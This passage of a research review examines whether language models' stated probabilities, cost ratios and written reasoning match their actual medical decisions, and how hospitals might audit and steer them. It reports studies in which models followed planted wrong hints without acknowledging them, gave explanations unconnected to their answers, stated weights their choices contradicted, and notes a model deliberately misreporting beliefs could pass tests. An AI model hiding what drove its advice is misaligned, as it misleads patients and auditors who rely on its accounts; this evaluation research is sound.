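These cost ratios mean little if models' stated probabilities have little to do with their decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the two are connected, using the same four diagnostic tasks and the same models. They sampled 200 patients per task and asked for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions, five times each. Their main tests allow for some randomness and assume no particular weighting, so a clear failure means no weighting could reconcile the decisions with the stated probabilities.

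One test checks whether a model's decisions reflect information about who is ill that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of illness, 20 of them are ill, and the model diagnoses 30. If the decisions reflect no extra information, about six of those 30 should be ill. If 12 are, the decisions reflect something the probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, both before and after the researchers recalibrated the probabilities to match how often patients were ill.

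The failures were often small. The researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 5% for both GPT-5 at high reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The failures were largest for heart disease, with an average reduction of 16%, and smallest for fever, with 2%.

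Another test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. It uses the quantity

$$m(p)=\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a,$$

where $q_a(p)$ is how often the model chooses action $a$ at a stated probability of $p$, and $d_a$ is how much more valuable that action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Suppose $d_a$ is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. A model that defers on 60% of patients and rules out disease in the rest has a total of 0.3. If it diagnoses 10% of a higher-risk group, defers on 60% and rules out disease in 30%, the total rises to 0.4, as it should.

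Yamin and colleagues sorted patients into five groups by stated probability, then used a computer to search for values of $d_a$ that would make the total rise from group to group. The total clearly rose in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was consistent with a total that never fell but sometimes stayed flat. No values worked for the remaining combination, Llama on the fever task.

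The researchers also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of disease and that a further test is equally likely to come back normal or abnormal. If it estimates a 10% chance of disease after a normal result and a 60% chance after an abnormal one, the average is 35%, which contradicts the original 30%. The models typically made considerably larger errors of this kind than a conventional statistical model, and none of them was consistently the best.

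Telling a model that its score would be based on squared error should not change its probability estimates for a patient. Doing so shifted Llama's estimates by about 22 percentage points, while they varied by about 10 points between repeats. For the other models, the shift was about the same size as their ordinary variation.

These failures are stronger evidence that the stated probabilities are inaccurate than that the model lacks stable weights, because a model could apply stable weights to an internal estimate that it reports inaccurately. Passing the tests would not settle the question either. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both of the main tests, its answers alone cannot distinguish it from a roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. But a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

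### Weights or reactions to a prompt

A sceptic could conclude that there is no weighting to find. On this view, a model produces whatever advice tends to follow a given prompt, and an analyst can always fit a cost ratio to the results, just as one can fit a straight line to any scatter of points. The model changed its decisions in response to its own probability estimate, which is good evidence for this view, since a decision-maker with settled beliefs and values would have had no reason to do so.

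But people would fail by the same standard. The wording of the survival figures changed many people's choices in the lung cancer experiment, and few would conclude that those people had no values. A more useful test is whether the fitted weights predict anything beyond the decisions that produced them, and Yamin and colleagues found that they do, to a degree. Weights from the plain diagnostic prompt predicted how much the models' decisions would improve when the researchers told the models which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56. The same weights did not predict the effect of supplying a probability, so their usefulness depends on how the prompt changes.

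The evidence best fits a weighting that belongs to a model together with its prompt, reasoning level and answer format. That may be enough for a hospital whose software builds every prompt from one template, because an auditor can test the template doctors use. A public chatbot's weighting is harder to describe because users choose their own words. If its threshold for a biopsy were 8% in one common wording, 12% in another and 20% in a third, the implied cost ratio would range from 11.5 down to 4. Men with risks below 8% or above 20% would get the same advice in all three wordings, but for a man at 15% the advice would depend on the wording.

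## Whether stated weights match the choices

An auditor can ask a model for its weights in one question, but needs many test cases for each prompt template to infer a weighting from the model's choices. A developer could put the stated weights on a value label the same day, but the label would mislead patients if the model's advice followed different weights.

### Asking models for their cost ratios

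Yamin and colleagues compared stated and revealed weights using the same models and diagnostic tasks from which they had inferred cost ratios. They asked each model for the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral, first for the condition in general and then for individual patients. They scored the stated costs, like the revealed ones, by how many of the model's decisions they matched.

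| Model | Decisions matched by costs stated in general | Decisions matched by costs stated for individual patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% |

The weights GPT-5 stated at minimal reasoning matched fewer decisions than choosing at random among the three actions, which would match about a third. The revealed weights matched between 61% and 82% of decisions. Describing a particular patient did not reliably make the stated weights more accurate, and it made DeepSeek-R1's less accurate.

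The models tended to overstate how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and GPT-5 also tended to overstate the cost of deferring. Suppose a model gives costs of 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, but its decisions fit costs of 2, 1 and 0.1. Under either set, the model should rule out the disease below a probability of 5%. The stated costs imply that it will defer up to 50% and diagnose above that, but it actually defers up to 90%. The stated costs will therefore match its decisions except for patients with a probability between 50% and 90%, so the share of decisions they match could be anywhere from none to all, depending on the patients.

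The score therefore measures how well the stated costs predict decisions for one group of patients. For GPT-5 at minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, it was 0% with both sets of stated costs. A model that defers on every patient would score 0% if it stated a deferral cost so high that deferring was never the best choice. With costs of 10 and 1 for the two errors, any deferral cost above 0.91 would be high enough.

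The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stated costs. Yamin and colleagues scored the revealed weights on the same decisions they had fitted them to, and describe no separate test cases. This probably gave the revealed weights only a small advantage, since just three costs were fitted to each task, and one far too small to explain the gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. Llama's case-specific costs, however, did almost as well as its revealed weights. In four of the 16 combinations of model and task, three of them involving Llama, at least one set of stated costs matched more decisions than the revealed weights did. This can happen because the revealed weights are fitted to make the decisions as probable as possible, which does not always maximize the number of decisions matched.

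A consistent bias in the model's stated probabilities can also distort the fitted weights. The model's stated cost ratio could then appear to contradict its decisions even if that ratio is accurate.

A bigger problem is that the general version of the question asked the model to help design a decision support system and say what the relative costs "should be". A doctor might recommend a ratio of ten for a national screening tool and use four in their own clinic. The study therefore shows that the models did not follow the costs they recommended, but not whether they could have described the costs they used if asked. The question about costs also described deferral as sending the patient for further testing, while the diagnostic question only asked whether the model could decide.

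These objections affect what we can conclude from the mismatch about the models' self-knowledge. They would not make the stated costs more useful on a developer's label, because those costs would still predict the models' advice poorly.

### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Researchers have found similar gaps outside medicine. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises several of these studies, including one in which a model's apparent consistency depended strongly on how the researchers questioned it.

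In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They worded each question ten ways and recorded how often a model endorsed a principle. Then they posed specific choices, such as whether a driverless car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one or two other people instead. A model that endorsed the principle 90% of the time and followed it in half of the specific cases would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's specific choices were the complete opposite of the principle it had endorsed.

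Some of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. Someone who thinks killing a person is three times as bad as letting one die would kill one person to save five, but not to save two. The general question allows only a yes or no answer, which can't express that weight. Medical principles have the same problem. If a model's stated principle is to respect patients' wishes, we still don't know how much harm it would accept to follow them.

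Forcing an answer can also create a preference that the model would not otherwise have expressed. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection. To get stated rankings, they asked which of two values mattered more in the abstract. To get revealed rankings, they used the models' choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. They then compared the rankings under three sets of rules:

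| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

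When the models could answer neutrally, they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings, which removed many weak preferences and probably explains the improvement in the second row. More capable models also had higher correlations under the second row's rules, but not under the others. In the third row, the models answered so many dilemmas neutrally that few choices remained. A model that answered neutrally in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas would leave only 60 choices for ranking 16 values.

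The correlation of 0.7 is therefore reassuring only for strong preferences. A hospital mostly needs to know a model's weights for close decisions, where the model is most likely to give a neutral answer. The software will still recommend something to each patient, even if "it depends" may be a reasonable answer to an abstract question about missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. An auditor would therefore have to ask what the answer depends on and test that with cases.

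The format of a question can also change how a model prioritizes medical conditions. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), the model Qwen ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in a list of ten conditions. When it had to choose between two patients with these conditions, it put the ear complaint first in 199 of 200 runs. One possible reason is that ringing in the ears can follow a head injury, and the model may have considered this only when comparing two patients. A hospital that published the ranking would have led readers to expect the opposite choice.

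*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined the internal activity of three models to find where a multiple-choice format affects their advice. While the models read the case, their internal signals for medical content and urgency were similar whether they would answer with a letter or in free text. The activity differed near the point where they selected an answer, when the medical signals were inactive and the activity mainly reflected the layout of the options. The study does not establish which mechanism caused the different answers, which were usually only one level of urgency apart. Still, it suggests that researchers who collect stated weights in one format and choices in another could mistake a formatting effect for a mismatch between the model's stated values and its choices.

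Broad judgements and choices can also agree. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models rated allocating treatment according to patients' past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.61 compared with 3.90 on a seven-point scale. When the models had to allocate the treatment, they chose at random in 82.6% of trials, which fits their objection. Neither the ratings nor the choices show how large a difference in benefit would have led the models to choose one patient over the other.

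### What a balanced explanation leaves out

Patients are more likely to judge a chatbot's priorities from the explanation that comes with its advice than to ask it for a cost ratio. Chandak and colleagues measured how fully these explanations covered the values on each side of the VALUEPRISM dilemmas. An LLM labelled each sentence with the ethical principles it discussed, except those that only restated the case. Two reviewers checked 1,119 sentences and considered the labels justified in about 86% of them.

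The coverage score gives each side of a dilemma half the total. For the psychiatric patient, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour holding the patient, and autonomy and justice favour discharge. An explanation that mentions every principle except justice covers all of the first side and half of the second, so it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The average across models was 0.86, so most explanations mentioned most of the values on both sides, even though the typical model gave nearly the same recommendation every time.

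A second score, for emphasis, replaces the yes-or-no count with the share of sentences about each principle, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may give more space to the values behind their choice. This is plausible, but the score cannot confirm it because it averages the two sides and would be the same if the rejected option had received the extra space.

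Even a balanced explanation would not disclose a weighting. Suppose a model tells the man with a 15% risk of high-grade prostate cancer that a biopsy could find a dangerous cancer early, that it is painful and can cause sepsis, and that on balance he should wait. The model could write this whether it counted a missed cancer as being as bad as five unnecessary biopsies or only one. The recommendation to wait implies that it counted a missed cancer as less than 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the explanation does not narrow that range.

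The amount of space given to each side is also a poor guide to its weight. A doctor may need five sentences to explain a rare complication and only one to mention the risk of death. A model's explanation would be much more informative if it included a threshold, such as recommending a biopsy if the man's risk were above 20%. That threshold implies a ratio of four, and anyone could test it by changing the risk in the prompt.

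### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

An explanation would be more useful to an auditor if it reliably described what led to the advice. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a chain of thought. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those steps affected the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five steps and quoted the part of the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

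*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found an even lower rate for Claude Opus 4.6-R. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one reasoning step changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Such results suggest that the model often does not rely on the steps it states, but they do not prove it. An exam question may contain three clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor who lost one would still give the same answer.

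Afolabi and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding a hint to the prompt. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without hints, all three answered at least 86% of the questions correctly. Claude acknowledged the wrong hint in 51% of cases, while the other two almost never did. A reader would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came mostly from the hint. If an insurer's system prompt influenced a recommendation in a similar way, the patient might not learn of it from the explanation.

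In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions. In one example, they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", but Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across the models with visible reasoning, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

The unchanged answers are weak evidence of a fault, because two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The unchanged reasoning is more worrying, since a careful explanation should at least mention the new detail. But most of the models tested were small and open, and the rate ranged from 26% to 96%, so the average may not apply to the best current systems.

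These studies used exam questions with a correct answer, so they did not measure how models weigh benefits against harms. They are relevant because a model that leaves a decisive hint out of its explanation could also leave out a decisive value. Scoring explanations for accuracy and thoroughness would not reveal the omission. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can do well on both even if its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

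One solution is to take the explanation from the same rule that makes the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this with VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The researchers tested explanations of ineligibility by removing the stated obstacle from the patient's record and checking whether the decision changed. VERDICT did substantially better on this test than the comparison systems. Eligibility for a trial depends mainly on meeting listed criteria, so the approach would be harder to apply to advice that requires weighing one outcome against another.

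### Training models to report their weights

The best evidence that models can describe their own weights comes from experiments in which researchers chose the weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was choosing a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

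The researchers then inferred the weights from new choices and, in separate sessions, asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The table shows the correlation between the reported and inferred weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

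The original models' reports were close to useless, so common sense about what people want in a condo does not explain the later accuracy. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half.

Training also helped with weights that nobody had deliberately given the models. For new characters making new types of decision, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This case is closer to that of a medical chatbot, whose developer has probably never chosen its cost ratios. The improvement suggests that developers could train models to give better answers than those Yamin and colleagues received.

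A high correlation between real and reported weights would not guarantee that the reported ratio between two harms is correct. Suppose a model's real weights for three harms are 10, 20 and 40, and it reports 50, 60 and 80. The correlation is perfect, but the third harm's real weight is four times the first's, while its reported weight is only 1.6 times the first's. Choosing a condo from a list of features also involves no diagnostic uncertainty.

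The experiments also do not show that the models were examining their own decision-making. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the training may also have changed what a model has stored about its preferences, so the model could be retrieving a fact about itself. An accurate retrieved fact would be good enough for a label, but later retraining might change the model's choices without changing the stored description, and the label would then be wrong.

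A follow-up study gives a reason to take that risk seriously. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, and compared two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training. The earlier copy's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. In the later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports had improved far more than its choices, although it had received no training in reporting. An auditor who looked only at the choices could easily have missed the improvement in its reports.

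Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but the standard training did not teach them to report accurately. Two of them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, tended to report the opposite of their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of accurate reporting. They prepared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they measured how similar the parts used for choosing were to those used for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so a low score for one model would not show that its reports were false. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial system may not have.

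### How people compare

People's stated weights also often fail to match their choices. The tuberculosis students, for example, gave a missed case more weight in their decisions than in their stated weights. Plunkett and colleagues report that the highest correlation researchers have found between people's stated and actual feature weights is about 0.80, only slightly above the figures for their trained models.

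People can also misjudge how well they have explained their preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants made a series of choices and wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent worked from the choices and another from the instructions. Participants then picked an agent to decide for them, and often misjudged which one performed better. The study concludes that people find their preferences hard to put into words and that a few choices can guide an agent effectively instead.

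The word "revealed" also means something slightly different for people, whose choices usually have real consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most studies ask models what they prefer without making them face the consequences, so it required models to carry out the tasks they chose. In the medical studies, the models made decisions about written cases, much like a person answering a survey. This matters less for a chatbot than for a doctor, because the chatbot's test output is the same kind of text a patient would receive.

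The human comparison shows that a mismatch does not prove deception or a lack of values, but it does not justify relying on a model's account of its own priorities. A hospital may have to accept a surgeon's account because it cannot ask the surgeon to decide 1,000 nearly identical cases. With a model, it can run those cases overnight and compare the decisions with the stated weights. It also has more reason to check the model, because a mistaken label could mislead everyone who uses it, while a surgeon's mistaken account affects only that surgeon's patients.

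## Whether a chosen weighting can be made to govern the advice

A hospital that finds a gap between a model's stated weights and its decisions can correct the stated weights or try to correct the decisions. If it has a weighting it is prepared to defend, it will want to correct the decisions. The easiest method is steering, which changes the model's decisions through instructions in its prompt, without retraining.

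### Numbers in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues tested steering on the four diagnostic tasks from which they had inferred cost ratios. They added numerical losses for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral to the prompt. They then re-estimated each model's ratios from its new decisions and compared them with the ratios implied by the prompt.

The researchers measured progress on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm by default, and they prompt it to treat a missed case as eight times as bad. A new ratio of 4 would be halfway to the target. They counted a result as on target if it covered between 80% and 120% of the distance, which in this example means a ratio between about 6 and 10.6.

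The ratios usually moved towards the target, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 at high reasoning reached the target most often, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning was the most likely to undershoot, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. The ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and a larger share for DeepSeek-R1.

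Measurement error may explain some of the shifts in the wrong direction. These were more common for the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than for the deferral ratio. A model that defers on nearly everyone gives little information about the first ratio, so the estimated starting point for that ratio may have been wrong. A small error can also change the result when the default is close to the target. If the target is 5, a move from 4.5 to 4.4 counts as a shift in the wrong direction.

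Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each prompt should reduce the loss from a model's errors, scored by the weights in the prompt. Suppose a model's unprompted decisions produce a loss of 100, and applying the new weights exactly to its own stated probabilities would produce a loss of 60. The predicted reduction is 40%. If its decisions after the prompt produce a loss of 80, the actual reduction is 20%. The correlation of 0.56 mentioned earlier is between these predicted and actual reductions. It rose to 0.91 when the researchers based the predictions on the weights each model had actually adopted.

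The researchers conclude that most of the discrepancy arose because the models adopted the new weights imperfectly. The 0.91 somewhat overstates how well the losses could be predicted, because the researchers estimated the adopted weights from the same decisions whose losses they were predicting. A hospital could not make that prediction before running the test. Even the best-fitting weights matched only 74% to 77% of each model's decisions under these prompts.

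Newer models follow a chosen weighting better. Yamin and colleagues tested seven ratios in emergency triage, from counting a missed emergency as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the reverse. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models did so when they could reason first, but otherwise barely adjusted their advice. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted theirs in the right direction, but by less than the ratio required, especially at the extremes.

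For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, an instruction specifying a ratio of five or ten raised the share of clear emergencies it caught by roughly 50% without adding unnecessary referrals. Changing the weighting alone would normally reduce one type of error while increasing the other, so the instruction also seems to have brought the model's decisions closer to its own estimates of risk.

A model that followed any weighting exactly could put patients at risk. An insurer could instruct it to treat an unnecessary visit as ten times as bad as a missed emergency, and it would then send patients to hospital only when the chance of an emergency exceeded 91%. Claude's muted response to such instructions would give patients some protection, but it would also hinder a hospital with a good reason for an unusual ratio. A developer could instead publish the range of ratios its model accepts and have the model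 refuse the rest.

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the number in it, at least for older models. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on the records of 768 women, asking them to classify each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompts used 11 cost ratios and three equivalent phrasings. A model passed the main test if a larger penalty for missed cases made it more likely to answer "high" and a larger penalty for false alarms made it less likely to do so.

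Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed, the larger model of each family with the original wording. When the prompt described a missed diagnosis as "[X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", the larger Qwen model became less likely to answer "high" as the number rose. In most of the other failures, the answers shifted in the same direction whichever error the larger number described, as if the models were responding only to the number's size.

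Liu and colleagues could recover both the patient's risk and which error would be worse from the models' internal activity, but the models did not combine the two correctly. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a wider range of models on decisions such as whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. They expressed the same rule as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for missed cases and false alarms, and as a bet. A 33% threshold, for example, is equivalent to counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet at two to one. The form of the instruction had much less effect on the most capable models. A hospital that uses such a model can expect a numerical weighting to move the model's advice in the right direction, but will need test cases to measure how far.

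### Patients' values in words

Few patients would express their values as a ratio. Basu tested how models respond to ordinary statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The test cases came from 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Software and a physician's review reduced the notes to 22 cases, and Basu used two of them. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

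Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with one preference statement each. The statements formed opposing pairs on six topics: involvement in decisions, length against quality of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural remedies. Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials, and rated how aggressive their own advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. Basu had predicted whether each of eight statements would raise or lower this rating. The other four, such as a wish to hear all the options, did not imply more or less aggressive care.

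| Model | Average shift in rating | Statements with a shift in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

In every trial that included the patient's values, the models marked them as acknowledged. Basu considers the contrast between this complete acknowledgement and the modest shifts a form of misalignment. But near-perfect acknowledgement was almost guaranteed, because the instructions required the models to integrate any stated preference explicitly into their reasoning, and the answer form had a true-or-false field for whether they had acknowledged it.

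The shifts were also larger than the paper suggests. Basu describes them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the largest possible shift on this scale is 4 points, so the observed shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of the maximum. The published figures appear to come from dividing by four twice. No model could have shifted by the full 4 points, because none started at an end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 in both cases, so it could move by at most 2 points, and its average shift was more than half of that.

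The models' starting ratings explain much of the rest. Claude and Gemini started at 2, a cautious rating. They moved by 2 points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible or was willing to take risks, but by half a point or less when the patient wanted fewer side effects or the safest option, possibly because their default advice already suited a cautious patient. Their only misses in the table were statements that left the average rating unchanged. A patient's values should change the advice only when the default conflicts with them, so a small average shift is not necessarily a fault.

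Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case:

| Change to the prompt | Average shift in rating | Statements with a shift in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.58 points | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option on several criteria | 0.92 points | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what the opposite values would change | 0.92 points | 4 of 8 |
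| Show examples of advice that follows a patient's values | 0.92 points | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt criticise the advice | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |
| Report the model's own default values first | 0.92 points | 5 of 8 |

Scoring the options on several criteria is a simple form of MCDA, and reporting default values resembles filling in a value label. None of the changes, including these two, produced a statistically significant gain, but the test had almost no chance of finding one. No prompt change altered more than five of the 13 ratings. Even five changes in the same direction would have given a p-value of about 0.06, and Basu required a value below 0.0083 after correcting for six comparisons. The critic could not have helped, because the experiment recorded its comments without passing them back to the model.

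The models' ratings of their own advice are also weak evidence that the recommended care changed. Basu presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases and independent clinicians. The pilot shows that models respond to patients' statements but doesn't establish whether they respond enough.

A stated preference that implies a specific recommendation would allow a stricter test, because no one would need to rate how aggressive the advice was. If a man would accept up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, the model should recommend a biopsy when his risk of such a cancer is 15% and advise against one when it is 8%.

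### Training a model to apply weights

If prompts are unreliable, a developer can train the model to follow the weights it receives. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this after separating two sources of bad decisions. They split the avoidable loss, $R$, as follows:

$$R = \left[L(a_{\text{stated}}) - L(a_{\text{best}})\right] + \left[L(a_{\text{actual}}) - L(a_{\text{stated}})\right]$$

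$L$ is the expected loss of an action given the patient's true probability of disease. The best action is $a_{\text{best}}$, the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were correct is $a_{\text{stated}}$, and the action the model takes is $a_{\text{actual}}$. The first bracket is the loss from stating a wrong probability, and the second is the loss from not acting on the stated probability.

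Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of an infection, and the weighting assigns a loss of 4 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm. Sending the patient for further evaluation has an expected loss of 0.7, and holding back has an expected loss of 1.2. Evaluation has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of infection is above 20%.

| Stated probability | Action taken | Loss from the probability | Loss from departing from it |
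|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Evaluate | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row the model makes the right decision despite its stated probability, perhaps because it used information that the probability left out.

The arithmetic is difficult for some models. When Sun and colleagues supplied both the probability and the costs, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the better action with medium reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning.

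The training experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and nine pairs of costs with thresholds from 10% to 90%. In one of the three tasks, the model used simulated clinical notes to estimate the probability of a respiratory infection and decide whether to send the patient for further evaluation. Training that rewarded only low-cost decisions improved the decisions but barely improved the stated probabilities. Training that rewarded only accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but helped much less with decisions the model made in a separate conversation. Rewarding both, on separate examples, improved both.

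The skill also transferred. On a task with artificial data, a model trained on four thresholds could apply five others. On the clinical task, training with two options still helped after the researchers added a third option, to defer. The model had learned to apply whatever weights the prompt contained, which would suit a developer whose customers want different ratios.

The evidence comes from small models and from simulated cases in which the researchers knew the true probability. Rewarding decisions alone could also give patients good reason to distrust sound advice, because the risk a model states might contradict its recommendation. For example, a model told to use a ratio of nine might correctly recommend a biopsy while telling a man that his risk is 6%, which is below the 10% threshold.

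### Leaving the weighing to a separate rule

If the model only estimates probabilities and ordinary code applies the published weights, the developer does not have to rely on the model to follow them. This design makes the second bracket in the formula above zero for every patient.

Suppose a hospital declares that a missed emergency is as bad as ten unnecessary visits, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The model estimates that three patients have a 6%, 12% and 40% chance of an emergency. The code sends the second and third to the emergency department. If the hospital lowers the ratio to five, the threshold rises to about 17% and the code sends only the third. The hospital doesn't have to rewrite the prompt or check whether the model has overcorrected.

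This works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 12 in every 100 patients given a 12% probability of an emergency have one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that an overconfident model shifts the effective threshold, so the code acts too often. It recommends models trained with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a model that reports its true estimate.

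Most of the models in the triage study ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a sample of its own cases and choose the cut-off that gives the lowest weighted cost. The figures in this example are invented, for a sample of 1,000 cases that includes 100 emergencies:

| Send when stated probability reaches | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary visits | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 5 to 1 |
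|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 260 | 290 | 275 |
| 5% | 5 | 130 | 180 | 155 |
| 9% | 12 | 90 | 210 | 150 |

At a weighting of ten to one, the 5% cut-off is best even though the formula gives 9%. The model put 47 patients' risk between 5% and 9%, but seven of them (about 15%) were emergencies, so the model's estimates for this group were too low. At five to one, the 9% cut-off is slightly better, because 15% is below the formula's 17% threshold for that ratio.

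Yamin and colleagues calculated cut-offs of this kind for 18 combinations of model and reasoning level. They chose and scored each cut-off on the same written cases, and the 64 clear emergencies in their main analysis were variations on only four cases. A hospital would need a more varied set of cases and would have to choose and test its cut-off again whenever the developer updated the model.

*Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) shows that anyone with calibrated probabilities can also use them to estimate the expected loss of any decision rule. A hospital could therefore compare several ratios before adopting one, although the paper's guarantees apply to averages and not to individual patients.

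### What the rule leaves to the model

Critics of this design can reply that the model still controls every input to the rule, and that even the probability may contain a value judgement. In the triage study, the model had to estimate the probability that the patient "genuinely" needed to be admitted to the emergency room. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 2% chance of dying overnight could disagree about whether he needs to be admitted. If a cautious model answers 70%, that number may already include the model's own weighting, and the hospital's ratio would then add caution a second time.

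Asking about events would largely solve this. The developer could ask for the chance that the patient will die or suffer permanent harm if he waits until morning, and the chance if he goes to hospital now. The hospital would then need a weight for each event, and the code would compare the two options.

The model may also choose which options the rule compares. Suppose a patient with a painful knee asks a chatbot what to do, and the model passes surgery and painkillers to the rule but omits physiotherapy. The rule will correctly pick the better of the two, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the omission. For common decisions, clinicians can fix the list of options and outcomes in advance. An open-ended chatbot has to generate the list itself, so a doctor or a second model would need to check it for omissions.

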